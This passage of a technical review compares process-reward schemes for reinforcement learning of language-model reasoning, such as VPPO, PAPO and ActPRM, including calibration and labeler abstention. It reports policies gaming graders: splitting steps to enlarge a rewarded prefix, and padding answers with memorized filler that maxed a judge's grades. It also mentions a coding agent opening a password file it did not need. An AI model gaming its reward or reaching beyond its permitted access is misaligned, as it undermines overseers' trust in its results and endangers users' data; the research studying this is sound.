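When at least one answer in a group is right, VeriGate does not use the PRM and penalizes every step of the wrong solutions, including the sound steps. *Save the Good Prefix* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) introduced Verifiable Prefix Policy Optimization (VPPO), which gives credit for those sound steps in every group. VPPO uses the PRM only to locate the first error in a wrong solution. That error has a definite location that can be checked against benchmarks, whereas nobody can say whether a step's true score should be 0.6 or 0.7.

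The method works as follows:

1. The policy numbers its steps, and the PRM scores each step of every wrong solution.
2. The first step with a score below 0.8 counts as the first error. The steps before it form the good prefix.
3. Every token of a right solution gets a value of 1. In a wrong solution, tokens in the good prefix get α, which is 0.5 in the main experiments, and all later tokens get 0.
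4. The algorithm averages the values within each solution, averages these results over the group, and subtracts the group average from every token's value. It doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

If all steps are equally long, solutions X and Y average 0.33 and 0.17, and the group average is 0.25. The sound steps X1, X2 and Y1 therefore get +0.25, and the other three get −0.25. If the group also contained right answers, its average would be higher, and the sound steps could get negative advantages. For a stronger, instruction-tuned model, the researchers raised any such negative advantage to zero.

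One example in the VPPO paper is the limit of (eˣ − cos x − x)/x² as x approaches 0. A correct solution uses L'Hôpital's rule and gets 1. An incorrect one expands the functions as Taylor series, which is a valid method, but miscounts the x² terms and gets 3/2. An outcome reward discourages the whole Taylor attempt. VPPO is meant to discourage only the part from the miscount onwards, so that the policy is more likely to try the series again and finish correctly.

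The PRM estimated that 88% of 3,000 wrong solutions collected while training Qwen3-4B-Base began with at least one correct step, and that the steps before the first error made up 34% of the total on average. When the researchers compared the PRM with OpenAI's o1 model on 300 solutions, the two located the first error at the same step in about 60% of cases. The PRM placed it earlier than o1 in 25%, so the correct portions may be longer than estimated.

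The researchers also tested whether these prefixes are useful. They sampled 32 solutions to each of the 30 problems in AIME25, the 2025 edition of the competition, and then sampled 32 continuations from the good prefix of each wrong solution. On eight problems, all 32 original attempts had failed but at least one continuation succeeded. The reverse happened on one problem. This shows that continuing from the prefixes can produce correct answers, but the comparison favors the continuations. A problem with 32 failures got up to 1,024 of them, and 1,024 fresh attempts might also have solved some of the eight.

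A theorem makes the case for prefix rewards in an idealized setting. It assumes that:

- every solution has H steps, with two options at each step;
- exactly one path leads to the right answer;
- the policy starts by choosing at random;
- the grader identifies the correct prefix without error.

With 20 steps, a random policy finds the path about once in a million attempts, and an outcome reward gives no learning signal until then. A prefix reward lets the policy learn the first choice, then the second, and so on. The expected number of attempts is at least proportional to 2^H/H with outcome rewards, but at most proportional to H log H with prefix rewards. This doesn't contradict Jia and colleagues, whose bound for outcome data requires data that cover the right path. The assumptions are far from ordinary practice, since a pretrained policy doesn't choose at random and a PRM makes mistakes.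 Because only one path is correct, there is also no alternative method that the grader might misjudge.

### What VPPO gained

The experiments compared VPPO with GRPO and with two other ways of using step grades. "Mixed" adds the average PRM score to the outcome reward with fixed weights. "RTS" gives a solution with a wrong answer a higher reward when a larger share of its steps is correct. Both apply a single reward to the whole solution. The table shows average accuracy on eight mathematics benchmarks, with 16 attempts per problem.

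| Model | GRPO | Mixed | RTS | VPPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 33.7% | 31.8% | 32.4% | 35.4% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 36.6% | 35.2% | 35.0% | 38.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 42.9% | 39.8% | 43.1% | 44.8% |

Mixed did worse than GRPO on all three models, and RTS did worse than GRPO on two of them. Adding step grades to the total reward can therefore give worse results than leaving them out. VPPO beat GRPO by 1.4 to 1.9 points.

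Pass@K measures how often at least one of K attempts is right, so Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. The researchers drew 256 solutions per problem from the 2024 and 2025 AIME competitions. If c of them were right, they estimated

Pass@K = 1 − C(256 − c, K) / C(256, K)

where C(n, K) is the number of ways to choose K items from n.

| Model | Pass@1, GRPO | Pass@1, VPPO | Pass@128, GRPO | Pass@128, VPPO |
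|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 15.4% | 17.4% | 49.9% | 53.4% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 19.1% | 20.5% | 53.3% | 59.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | 28.1% | 29.5% | 68.1% | 70.6% |

The gains at 128 attempts suggest that VPPO leaves the policy able to solve more problems, although Pass@K counts solved problems and doesn't show whether the policy solved them in new ways. However, Qwen3-4B did slightly worse with VPPO than with GRPO at 8 and 16 attempts.

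VPPO also caused the step-splitting that VeriGate's sums could reward. When VPPO rewarded every token before the first error, the policy learned to split large steps into many small ones, which moved text out of the faulty step and into the rewarded prefix. The researchers countered this by withholding the reward from the last part of the prefix, a stretch as long as the problem statement. The number of steps fell sharply, and the 4B base model's average rose from 34.4% to 35.4%. *Save the Good Prefix* acknowledges that the method still depends on how the policy numbers its own steps.

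### Grading the reasoning only behind right answers

The reverse rule starts from the worry that a policy can earn a reward for persuasive reasoning that leads nowhere. Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Posterior-GRPO*, apply it to programming. They add a format reward to

R = R_out + R_out × R_think

where R_out is 1 if the program passes every test and 0 otherwise, and R_think is a learned model's score, from 0 to 1, for the reasoning as a whole. If a test fails, the reasoning score drops out. In terms of the general formula, g_t is 1 for every step of a successful attempt and 0 for every step of a failed one, with a single grade covering all the steps.

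The learned model needs examples of good and bad reasoning, so the researchers had a language model rewrite solutions to make them more or less accurate, rigorous and coherent. A 7-billion-parameter coding model trained with the learned model's reasoning score averaged 57.4% across several programming benchmarks, compared with 54.9% without it.

When Fan and colleagues removed the gate and added the reasoning score to every attempt, the score rose to nearly 1.0 within 50 training steps, but programming performance stagnated. Weighting the score by the share of tests passed worked better than removing the gate, but not as well as the strict gate.

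*PAPO* (Tan, Yu et al., 2026) uses a similar gate but combines the two signals after normalization. A language model grades the reasoning in each solution with a correct answer, giving 1 if it is fully correct, 0.5 if it has minor issues and 0 if it has a fatal flaw. The algorithm normalizes the outcome rewards over the whole group and the reasoning grades over only the solutions with correct answers, then adds the two resulting advantages.

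PAPO restores a training signal in groups where every answer is right, which VeriGate leaves unchanged. In one GRPO run, the share of answers with zero advantage grew from about 40% to 69% as the policy improved. PAPO held it at about 44%. On OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, the 7-billion-parameter model peaked at 51.3% with PAPO and 46.3% with GRPO. Across five models and six benchmarks, PAPO won 28 of 30 comparisons.

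Tan and colleagues also trained a policy on the judge's grades alone. Accuracy rose to 44.0%, but then the answers kept getting longer, and within 100 training steps accuracy fell from 29.6% to 2.4% as the judge's grades reached their maximum. The final answers were memorized filler unrelated to the question. *VeriGate* and *Posterior-GRPO* describe milder versions of this failure, so it does not seem limited to one grader. Giving random grades to right answers did worse than plain GRPO.

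### A lucky answer and an unfinished one

The four answers to the face-mask problem show how differently these rules treat the same reasoning. A is right and sound. B is right but contains "2 days in a day". C starts well and then makes an error, and D is wrong from the start. Suppose the grader gives A's reasoning 1 and B's 0.5, locates every first error correctly, and all steps have the same length. Leaving out VPPO's trimming, the advantages are:

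| Scheme | A, sound and right | B, right by luck | C, sound first step | C, faulty second step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO and VeriGate | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| VPPO | +0.44 | +0.44 | −0.06 | −0.56 |
| Posterior-GRPO | +1.26 | +0.70 | −0.98 | −0.98 |
| PAPO | +2 | 0 | −1 | −1 |

(VPPO's figures are smaller partly because it doesn't divide by the standard deviation.)

VeriGate and VPPO don't address the lucky answer or the trace errors that Uesato and colleagues measured, because neither method applies the PRM to correct solutions. They do improve learning from failures. PAPO removes all encouragement from B, and Posterior-GRPO removes some of it.

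VPPO treats the sound opening of C most favorably. Posterior-GRPO and PAPO discourage it along with the error. This is a real drawback in programming, where Fan and colleagues note that code based on sound reasoning often fails because of a slip such as a missing import. They also observe that working code almost always rests on sound reasoning. If both observations hold, their gate withholds credit from much good reasoning in failed attempts, while successes despite unsound reasoning are fairly rare.

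Two schemes fall between these positions. *PRPO* (2026) keeps step grades for both right and wrong answers, but shifts them by the outcome advantage. *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Rezaei Ravari, Lehmann and Vahdati, 2026) also keeps PRM scores for all answers, but subtracts from each wrong answer's score the average for the wrong answers in its group. In one example, a solution reads well but assumes without justification that four variables are equal. It scores 0.736, and the wrong answers in its group average 0.643, so its bonus is only 0.093. The bonuses for a group's wrong answers therefore average zero, and a wrong answer gets a positive bonus only if it scores above the group's wrong-answer average. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained this way reached 74.9% on 500 MATH problems, compared with 69.7% for an outcome-only method that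 used twice as many attempts per problem.

### What happens to an unfamiliar step

Suppose that X2, the second step of solution X, is sound but unfamiliar, and the PRM gives it 0.1 instead of 0.9. With VeriGate, this mistake lowers the step's advantage from +0.40 to −0.59. VPPO wrongly treats X2 as the first error, and its advantage falls from +0.25 to −0.17. Ordinary GRPO would have given it zero advantage because both answers are wrong. On a problem that the policy never solves, both schemes can therefore train the policy to avoid a promising new idea.

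*VeriGate* compares PRM scores with the correctness of answers on three datasets, which gives some indication of how likely the PRM is to make this mistake. The match is reasonable on 500 MATH problems, worse on OlympiadBench and worst on DAPO-MATH, where many correct solutions get low scores. Yet VeriGate relies on the PRM for hard problems, and on DAPO-MATH the gate would switch to the PRM for about four problems in five. The survey of reward models by Liu and colleagues finds a similar weakness more generally, with reliability falling when the subject or difficulty of the problems changes, or the format of the reasoning.

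VeriGate has two safeguards. First, the PRM has no influence on a group in which at least one attempt succeeds. If an unfamiliar method produces the only right answer among eight attempts, all its steps get an advantage of about +2.65, regardless of their PRM scores. Second, credit is summed over later steps, so a low-scoring step still gets credit if it leads to high-scoring ones. This protects a single odd step in a familiar solution better than it protects a long argument in an unfamiliar style. *VeriGate* acknowledges that systematic PRM biases can still affect training on all-wrong groups.

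VPPO's threshold is strict for unfamiliar steps. A score of 0.75 suggests that a step is probably fine, but VPPO treats it as an error. A scheme that accounted for the PRM's confidence could leave the step ungraded. The researchers chose the threshold using 1,700 wrong solutions with known first errors. The PRM correctly identified the first error in 63.2% of them, flagged an earlier step in 25.0%, flagged a later step in 7.3% and found no error in 4.5%.

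*Save the Good Prefix* describes stopping early as benign because the policy still gets credit only for correct steps, but every sound step after the supposed error gets the same penalty as the real mistake. If some answers in the group are right, GRPO would have penalized those steps anyway, so VPPO mostly just fails to spare them. The harm is greater when every answer is wrong, because GRPO would not have penalized them. The stronger protection is that VPPO never applies the PRM to a right solution, so a new method that reaches the answer earns full reward.

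PAPO lacks this protection because it grades exactly the solutions that reach the right answer. A sound solution could get B's grade of 0.5 if the judge doesn't recognize its method, and its advantage would then also be 0. The penalty grows as the policy improves. In a group with two correct solutions by familiar methods, one correct solution by an unfamiliar method and one wrong solution, the unfamiliar one gets an advantage of −0.84 with PAPO and +0.15 with Posterior-GRPO. Once every answer is right, both schemes give a negative advantage to solutions whose reasoning gets a below-average grade. Rezaei Ravari and colleagues' scheme doesn't centre the scores of right answers, so even a low positive score adds a little reinforcement.

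PAPO's judge reads a reference solution along with the policy's answer, which should make real mistakes easier to spot. Its grades matched the majority vote of three human annotators on 94.6% of 332 right answers. But the annotators read the same reference solutions, and the answers came from an ordinary 7-billion-parameter model on MATH problems. The result is good evidence that the judge can grade standard reasoning, but it provides little evidence of how the judge would grade a correct proof very different from the reference.

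### Learning from hard problems without step grades

There are remedies other than step grades for a group of wrong answers. Liu, Dhole and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning*, built puzzles that ask a model to work out the price of a dish from a chain of equations. In half of them, a missing equation makes the price impossible to determine, and the right response is "Unknown". Three small models trained with GRPO all learned to answer "Unknown" every time, so they got every answerable puzzle wrong.

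A method called ANCHOR adds a correct worked solution to each group as if the policy had written it, so the group always contains a success to compare with the failures, and no PRM is needed. Qwen-3-1.7B gained the most, rising from 50% to 99.3% accuracy, while the other two models reached 65.7% and 60.6%. Starting with easier puzzles also worked well for two of the three models, which reached 97.1% and 94.1%, but it failed completely for the smallest.

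These remedies avoid a PRM's mistakes, but they need worked solutions or suitable easier problems. The puzzle generator easily supplies both, while a hard research problem may have neither. ANCHOR also trains the model to follow the worked solution's route, so a failed attempt by another route gets a negative advantage even if its first steps were promising.

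## Low-confidence steps and labelers who abstain

VPPO's fixed threshold does not depend on how sure the PRM is. A designer who wants to allow for the PRM's doubt can escalate doubtful steps to a better grader, such as an expert or a stronger model, and use that grader's verdict. The opposite option is to withhold the grade, so that g_t is 0 in the general formula and only the outcome reward affects the step.

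The scheme has to identify which steps are doubtful. This is hard because the policy, the PRM and the human graders can each have low confidence in different steps.

### Who is unsure

A policy is uncertain when it spreads its probability over several quite different next steps. A PRM is uncertain when its score is near the middle of the scale, or when slightly different versions of it give different scores. Graders disagree when separate people or models reach different verdicts on the same step. These three invented steps show how the signals can diverge:

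| Step | Policy | PRM | Two human graders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solving x² − 5x + 6 = 0 by factoring, when the quadratic formula would work as well | Torn between two methods | Confident that the step is sound | Both approve |
| "By symmetry, both players win equally often", in a game that favours whoever moves first | Confident | Confident that the step is sound | One approves, one rejects |
| A correct use of a theorem that few people know | Confident | Versions range from 0.2 to 0.9 | Both reject |

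Sending the factoring step to an expert would waste time, because the policy is only choosing between two good methods. In the symmetry step, the graders' disagreement is the only sign of the fault. With the obscure theorem, the graders agree but are both wrong, and only the process reward model's uncertainty suggests that the step should be checked again.

The vocabulary in this area is not settled. Qiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief*, use "policy uncertainty" for something else entirely. Many PRMs learn from Monte Carlo labels. To make one, a model completes the solution several times from a given step, and the label is the share of completions that reach the right answer. The label therefore depends on which model does the completing. If q₁ is that model's true chance of success from the step, and q₂ is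 the chance for the model whose work the PRM now scores, then

PRM score − q₂ = (PRM score − q₁) + (q₁ − q₂)

Qiao and colleagues call the first bracket PRM uncertainty and the second policy uncertainty. If the PRM gives 0.80, the labeling model would succeed 75% of the time, and the current policy would succeed 40% of the time, the total error is 0.40. Of that, 0.35 is policy uncertainty, the gap between the two models' success rates. This gap can be large even when the policy is entirely sure of its next step.

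### Escalating the steps a PRM doubts

Active learning is a family of methods in which a model helps choose the examples that get labels. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning*, apply it to step labels with a method called ActPRM. Their PRM has one shared network with many output heads, each of which gives its own score. A step counts as doubtful if either of these holds:

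- the average score is between 0.05 and 0.95;
- the standard deviation of the heads' scores is above 0.005.

The two tests detect different problems. If every head gives 0.6, the scores match but indicate that the step could be right or wrong. If half give 0.96 and half give 1.00, the average is high, but the scores differ enough to fail the second test. Using both tests worked better than using either alone.

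In ActPRM, a stronger reasoning model, QwQ-32B, labels a solution if any step up to the first predicted error is doubtful. The PRM trains only on these solutions. On a pool of 100,000 solutions, ActPRM matched the F1 score from labeling everything, about 0.67, with half the annotation. The score comes from ProcessBench, a benchmark for finding the first wrong step in a solution, and combines accuracy on faulty solutions with accuracy on faultless ones. Choosing solutions at random with the same annotation budget scored 3.3 points lower.

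Duan and colleagues picked the two thresholds by trying twelve combinations on the same benchmark. This may inflate the headline result slightly, but most of the other combinations also beat random choice. The more serious limitation is that ActPRM sends a solution to the stronger model only when the PRM is uncertain. In the symmetry example, every head would give a high score, so the solution would never be sent.

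A doubtful step can also get more computation instead of a better grader. In *From Static to Dynamic*, Ma, Qi and colleagues (2025) start with six Monte Carlo completions per step and add more, up to 32, where the success rate is still unclear. If half the completions succeed, the standard error is about 0.20 with six completions and 0.09 with 32. More sampling gives a better estimate of how often the completing model succeeds, but it can't show whether the step is sound. They also use the success rates as labels without rounding them to 0 or 1, and argue that uncertain labels near 0.5 then have a weaker effect on training. But a label of 0.5 can also be very precise, for example if it comes from ten thousand completions of which half succeed.

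### Looking for confident mistakes

Lightman and colleagues also used active learning, but they looked for steps where the PRM was confident and wrong. They showed labelers "convincing wrong-answer solutions", which had a high PRM score and a wrong final answer. Checking the final answer shows that the PRM missed at least one mistake, which its confidence alone could not show. Labels on these solutions are therefore likely to be useful for training the PRM.

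They couldn't afford to test this strategy against an alternative with human labelers, so they used their large PRM as the labeler for smaller ones. The experiment went as follows:

1. A small selector PRM learned from one solution to each problem.
2. It scored 1,000 further solutions per problem.
3. For each training set, 80% of the chosen solutions were the highest-scoring ones with wrong answers. The other 20% were the highest-scoring of those that remained, whether right or wrong.
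4. The large PRM labeled the chosen solutions, and a new small PRM learned from those labels.

Lightman and colleagues estimate that this selection made the data about 2.6 times as efficient, based on how quickly performance rose with and without it. The figure is a ratio of two fitted slopes, not a measured saving in human labor, and the PRM trained on the largest selected set fell slightly below the trend. Retraining the selector during the process was unstable and brought no improvement.

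The strategy also made labelers much less likely to see an unusual method that worked than one that failed. In the main phase of the human data collection, only 13.2% of the labeled solutions ended in a correct answer. Labelers still approved most individual steps, because even a wrong solution usually starts well.

### Dropping unreliable labels

Where expert labels are too expensive, developers often use several cheap automatic graders and keep the labels that look reliable. Chan, Hajiramezanali and colleagues (2026) do this in *DC-W2S* for biology questions, such as whether suppressing one gene in a certain type of cell changes the activity of another. They collected 351,000 written solutions and six verdicts on each step. Three verdicts came from a language model that judged the step with different background material each time, and three from Monte Carlo completions by models of different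 sizes. The majority verdict became the label.

The first reliability test is self-consensus:

self-consensus = 1 − variance of the verdicts

With verdicts of 0 or 1, a unanimous vote gives 1. A five-to-one vote gives 0.86, four to two gives 0.78, and an even split gives 0.75. The second test, neighbourhood consensus, is the average self-consensus of the 20 steps whose text is most similar. Together, the tests sort steps into four groups:

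| Group | Graders agree on the step | Graders agree on its neighbours | Value for training a PRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | Yes | Yes | The best group on its own |
| P2 | Yes | No | Useful alongside P1 for predicting the direction of a gene's response |
| P3 | No | Yes | Weak on its own, but useful alongside P1 for predicting whether a gene responds in a new cell line |
| P4 | No | No | Weak on its own, sometimes helpful alongside P1 |

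The training procedure can then mask a group, leaving its labels out of the calculation that updates the PRM. To test each PRM, the researchers used it to choose the best of eight solutions to questions about a cell line left out of its training data. A PRM trained only on P1 labels, about 62% of the total, reached an F1 of about 64%, almost the same as one trained on all the labels. (F1 combines precision and recall for the final predictions.) In a separate test, training on 100,000 solutions chosen for a balanced mix of the four groups gave an F1 of 64.5%, compared with 64.0% for the full 351,000.

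This is good evidence that many of the labels were redundant, but weaker evidence that filtering produces a better PRM. When another model wrote the solutions, the full set gave 70.6% and the two filtered sets gave 69.7% and 68.4%. On a different biology task, the filtered sets did better, at about 89% against 87.4% for the full set, but the solution-writing model also scored 87.4% without any PRM.

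Agreement among these six graders is also less reassuring than agreement among six independent experts. They all belong to the Qwen3 family, as does the model that wrote the solutions, so they may share the same misconceptions. The neighbourhood test doesn't fix this, because it averages how strongly the graders agree on neighbouring steps, not which verdict they agree on. A step unanimously graded "correct" still passes if all its neighbours were unanimously graded "incorrect". The version that uses only text similarity also finds 20 neighbours for every step, however distant they are, so an unusual step can pass because the closest familiar steps happened to be easy to judge.

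P4 probably contains much of the unfamiliar reasoning. Chan and colleagues expected it to lower performance and were surprised that adding it to P1 sometimes helped. They suggest that P4 contains a few informative steps that are hard but not wrong. If so, masking P4 discards some of the labels most useful for training a PRM to judge unfamiliar reasoning.

### Letting the PRM overrule its labels

*Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) corrects doubtful labels instead of dropping them. It starts from about a million steps with Monte Carlo labels, which count a step as correct if at least one of eight completions from it reaches the right answer.

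Such labels can mark a faulty step as good if the model later corrects it, or a sound step as bad if the model makes mistakes afterwards. To deal with the first problem, a language model checks the successful completions for later steps that correct the step being labeled, and completions that contain one then count as failures. This raised the labels' F1 against human judgements from 0.671 to 0.729 for the labeling model used to build the training data.

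To deal with the remaining errors, the researchers train a PRM on the corrected labels and then let it change them:

new label = PRM score, if it differs from the old label by more than δ; otherwise the old label

They repeat this for three rounds, with δ at 0.3, then 0.2, then 0.1, and retrain the PRM each time. The results were:

| Labels used for training | F1 on ProcessBench | Accuracy when choosing the best of eight solutions |
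|---|---|---|
| Original Monte Carlo labels | 30.4 | 71.5% |
| After removing recoveries | 44.3 | 74.7% |
| After the PRM's relabeling | 57.4 | 75.9% |

In one example, a solution treats 481 as prime, although it is 13 × 37. The PRM trained on the original labels gave this step 88.9 out of 100, and the final PRM gave it 35.8. The gains are large for finding errors but less impressive for choosing answers, since a majority vote among the eight solutions got 75.8% right. Xie and colleagues did not use the PRM in reinforcement learning.

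The relabeling rule assumes that when the PRM's score differs greatly from a label, the label is probably wrong. This is reasonable for the kinds of steps that are common in the training data, but least reliable for unfamiliar ones. Suppose a sound but unusual step has a label of 1 because several completions from it reached the right answer, and the PRM scores it 0.2. The gap is 0.8, so the rule changes the label to 0.2. This replaces evidence that the step works with the PRM's bias against unfamiliar steps.

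Masking and relabeling change the PRM's training data, but they don't make the PRM abstain when it later grades a policy. To withhold step rewards where the PRM is likely to be wrong, the designer needs a PRM whose confidence is reliable on unfamiliar problems.

### Confidence on unfamiliar problems

A PRM is well calibrated if its scores match the observed frequencies, so that solutions with a score of 0.7 succeed about 70% of the time. The usual measure is expected calibration error. It sorts scores into bins and averages the gaps:

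ECE = Σ (share of cases in the bin) × |average score − actual success rate|

If a PRM gives 0.9 to every step in a test set, and 40% of those steps lead to a correct answer, its calibration error is 0.5.

In *Know What You Don't Know*, Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025) measured the error in the scores that Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, a leading small process reward model (PRM), gave to partial solutions by six models. For R1-Qwen-7B, a small model derived from DeepSeek-R1, the error was 0.11 on MATH problems and 0.51 on the harder AIME problems. Nearly all the AIME error came from overestimates. A rule that withholds step rewards only when the PRM's confidence is low would therefore often not apply on the harder problems, where it matters most.

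These numbers, however, evaluate the scores as forecasts of success. If the policy writes a sound step on an AIME problem and then gets lost, a high score for that step is too optimistic as a forecast but correct as a judgement of the step. This probably explains some of the apparent overconfidence. For the same reason, good calibration would not show which unfamiliar steps are sound.

Park and colleagues retrained the PRM's output layer on 500 MATH questions so that it predicts a range of plausible success rates instead of a single number. Calibration error on AIME fell from 0.51 to 0.07, but a model can get a low calibration error on a hard test by giving nearly everything a low score, so the drop is less impressive than it looks. The lower end of each range then determined how many solutions to sample, up to 64. On AIME, the procedure used 96% of that maximum on average because it rated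 almost every problem as very hard. Those ratings may well be correct, but they do little to show which steps to trust.

In *Distributional Process Reward Models*, Ma, Hadfield-Menell and Greenewald (2026) later tested the same PRM on the same model's solutions and found that much less of the calibration error was corrected. Their method reduced the error on AIME from 0.77 to 0.42, and their version of the earlier method reduced it to 0.43. The starting figures differ between the two studies, so only the changes within each are comparable. On MATH, the new method reduced the error from 0.19 to 0.03, although that test included questions from the method's training set. Calibration was good on problems close to the training set but still poor on problems further from it.

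Qiao and colleagues separated the two sources of error in tests on problems with images. With the labeling model unchanged, the PRM's errors were much larger on a type of geometry problem left out of its training. With a weaker model completing the solutions, the PRM overestimated success even on familiar types. Their remedy is neither escalation nor withholding. They train several reward models, weight each according to how reliable it seems, and then shift weight towards those that give lower scores:

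new weight ∝ old weight × exp(−score / β)

Suppose two equally reliable models give a step 0.9 and 0.3. Their plain average is 0.6, but with β set to 0.5, the lower score gets 77% of the weight and the combined score falls to 0.44. If both models had given 0.6, the combined score would have been 0.6, so disagreement alone lowers it by 0.16. This is a sensible way to guard against overestimates when choosing between finished solutions, but in policy training it would again penalise sound steps that the reward models disagree about.

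### What PRM800K labelers could decline to judge

Labelers for PRM800K, the dataset of human step labels behind *Let's Verify Step by Step*, were allowed to abstain. About 95% of the labels come from the second phase of collection. OpenAI's instructions for that phase listed three main ratings, "Great", "Okay" and "Bad", which became positive, neutral and negative labels, and a fourth choice, "Unsure".

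| What the labeler meets | What the instructions or records provide for |
|---|---|
| A correct step that takes at most about 30 seconds to check and helps to solve the problem | Great |
| A correct and checkable step that adds nothing | Okay |
| A step that needs pencil and paper to check | Bad |
| A step that relies on a theorem too obscure for a quick web search | Bad |
| Something that the instructions don't cover | Unsure, "sparingly" |
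| A solution that takes too long, or unclear instructions | The labeler gives up and moves on |

The 30 seconds were a guide, and labelers could take longer if they were rusty in the subject. Even so, the rule has labelers reject most steps where one might expect them to abstain. "Unsure" was mainly for reporting gaps in the instructions, which OpenAI planned to review and fill. A labeler who wavered between "Okay" and "Bad" was supposed to pick one. The released data also have a flag for steps that a labeler did not know how to label, and the documentation describes it as rarely used.

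A reasonable defence of the rule is that a policy that skips five lines of algebra can write them out, after which each line is easy to check. In school and competition mathematics, rejecting steps that are hard to verify therefore partly rewards clear explanation. The rule is harsher on steps that remain hard to check however carefully the policy explains them. The negative label doesn't distinguish wrong steps from steps that would take too long to check, so nobody can tell from the ratings alone how many sound steps the rule rejected.

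A labeler who marks a step "neutral" is judging it rather than abstaining. Lightman and colleagues introduce the label for ambiguity, but their labeling instructions define a neutral step as correct, reasonable and easy to verify, without progress towards the solution. For example, when finding the last digit of 2^10000, listing the last digits of 2, 4, 8 and 16 is useful because it begins to reveal a pattern. If the solution is still listing them at 2^10 without mentioning the pattern, the step is only "Okay", the neutral rating. In choosing between solutions, the best results came from treating neutral labels as positive, which would make little sense if they marked steps that nobody could assess.

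The training data excludes most real abstentions. The team collected 1,085,590 step labels and kept about 800,000, after removing labels collected for quality control and labels from tasks that a labeler could not complete. The published totals do not separate these two groups, so the number of abandoned tasks is unclear.

Labelers also saw the correct final answer, though not a reference solution. Lightman and colleagues left out reference solutions to avoid favouring one route, which helps solutions that use unfamiliar methods. They included the final answer to help labelers notice their own misunderstandings. But most solutions in the second phase had wrong answers, so labelers usually knew that there was an error to find, and they may have suspected any step they could not follow.

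### How abstentions distort the data

Suppose a policy writes 1,000 steps. The labelers are familiar with 900 of them, including 45 that are faulty, and unfamiliar with the other 100, including 20 that are faulty. They judge every familiar step correctly. They abstain on 80% of the sound unfamiliar steps and 80% of the faulty ones, and judge the rest correctly.

| | Steps | Faulty | Share faulty |
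|---|---|---|---|
| All steps | 1,000 | 65 | 6.5% |
| Labeled steps | 920 | 49 | 5.3% |
| Abstentions | 80 | 16 | 20% |

Sixteen of the 65 faults have no label, so the measured fault rate is slightly too low and the policy looks better than it is. The mix of steps changes much more, with unfamiliar steps falling from 10% of the data to about 2%. A PRM has only 20 of them to learn from, four of which are faulty.

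Marking all 80 abstentions as bad, under the PRM800K rule, would catch the 16 missing faults but also reject 64 sound steps. The data would then have 84 of the 100 unfamiliar steps labeled bad, when only 20 are. A PRM trained on these labels could score well on average just by learning to treat unfamiliar steps as wrong.

Statisticians call this the problem of selectively missing labels. A bank faces it when it studies which borrowers repay, because it sees repayments only on the loans it granted. If the chance of a missing label depends only on something researchers can observe, they can correct for it by weighting. In the labeling example, each labeled unfamiliar step stands for five, since labelers judged one in five. The four faults labeled in unfamiliar steps count as 20, and adding the 45 in familiar steps gives the true total of 65.

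This works only because the labelers abstained equally often on sound and faulty steps. Suppose instead that they abstained on all 20 faulty unfamiliar steps and on 60 of the 80 sound ones. There are still 80 abstentions, but the 20 labeled unfamiliar steps are now all sound. Weighting them by five gives an estimated fault rate of zero among unfamiliar steps and 4.5% overall. The labeled data would look the same if unfamiliar steps really were all sound, so someone would have to review some of the abstentions to find out. Labelers could quite plausibly abstain more often on faulty steps, since a faulty argument is often harder to follow than a sound one.

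### When an abstention is worth its price

The theory of classification with a reject option asks when a grader should decline to decide. (The "reject" in the name refers to rejecting the case, not the step.) Let p be the chance that a step is faulty. Approving a faulty step costs F, rejecting a sound one costs S, and passing the step to someone who can settle the matter costs c. The expected costs are:

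- p × F for approving the step;
- (1 − p) × S for rejecting it;
- c for passing it on.

The grader should choose the option with the smallest expected loss. If F and S are both 1 and c is 0.1, the grader should approve steps with p below 0.1, reject those with p above 0.9 and abstain on the rest. In the example, the grader should approve familiar steps, which are faulty 5% of the time, and abstain on unfamiliar ones, which are faulty 20% of the time.

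The formula also shows when the PRM800K rule makes sense. For the 80 abstentions, approving every step gives a loss of 16F and rejecting every step gives a loss of 64S, so rejecting is better only if a missed fault is more than four times as bad as a rejected sound step. That could easily be true of an action that deletes files, but it is much less plausible for a line of algebra followed by an answer check.

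The theory assumes that the grader knows p and that someone else takes over the case, at a fixed penalty, when the grader abstains. Both assumptions are questionable in selective step supervision. The calibration results make the first doubtful for unfamiliar problems. The second fails if a scheme leaves the step ungraded, because no one takes over and the penalty is whatever harm the step causes. A PRM trained on the remaining labels may also lose the information that a labeler abstained. A designer could preserve it by training the PRM to predict abstentions as a separate label, and withholding the step reward or calling in an expert wherever it predicts one.

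Escalation restores the theory's assumption, provided that the second grader is really better. Suppose an expert judges 90% of both sound and faulty steps correctly. Suppose also that a stronger model recognises 90% of sound steps but only half of the faults, because it shares some of the first graders' misconceptions. For the 80 abstentions:

| Treatment | Faults caught, of 16 | Sound steps rejected, of 64 | Further reviews |
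|---|---|---|---|
| Leave ungraded | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mark as bad | 16 | 64 | 0 |
| Ask the stronger model | 8 | about 6 | 80 |
| Ask the expert | about 14 | about 6 | 80 |

Both forms of escalation avoid most of the false rejections. Experts are the better choice here but are too slow for reinforcement learning, so they could instead label difficult examples for a PRM or check a small share of the policy's work. Stronger models are affordable at scale, and ActPRM shows that they can supply useful labels where a PRM is uncertain. However, ActPRM's PRM, the model that wrote its solutions and the stronger grader all come from the Qwen developers. A grader closely related to the PRM is less useful on an unfamiliar step, because the step may be unfamiliar to both models.

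## Step rewards limited to safety-relevant actions

The grader can be limited to actions that could cause harm, such as deleting files, sending data or calling a sensitive tool, while the outcome reward governs how the policy solves the task. Selection by confidence, in contrast, treats a doubtful line of algebra the same as a doubtful command to delete a folder. In the general formula, g_t is 1 for potentially harmful actions and 0 for all others, and s_t is negative if the action is harmful and 0 if it isn't.

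The rule suits agents, which are models that act through tools such as file systems, email and code interpreters. Each tool call is a separate step, so nobody has to decide where a step begins. Graders never grade the agent's choice of algorithm, so their limited knowledge can't discourage an unusual one. Penalizing the action itself also covers harm that the outcome check misses, as with the coding agent that opened a password file it didn't need.

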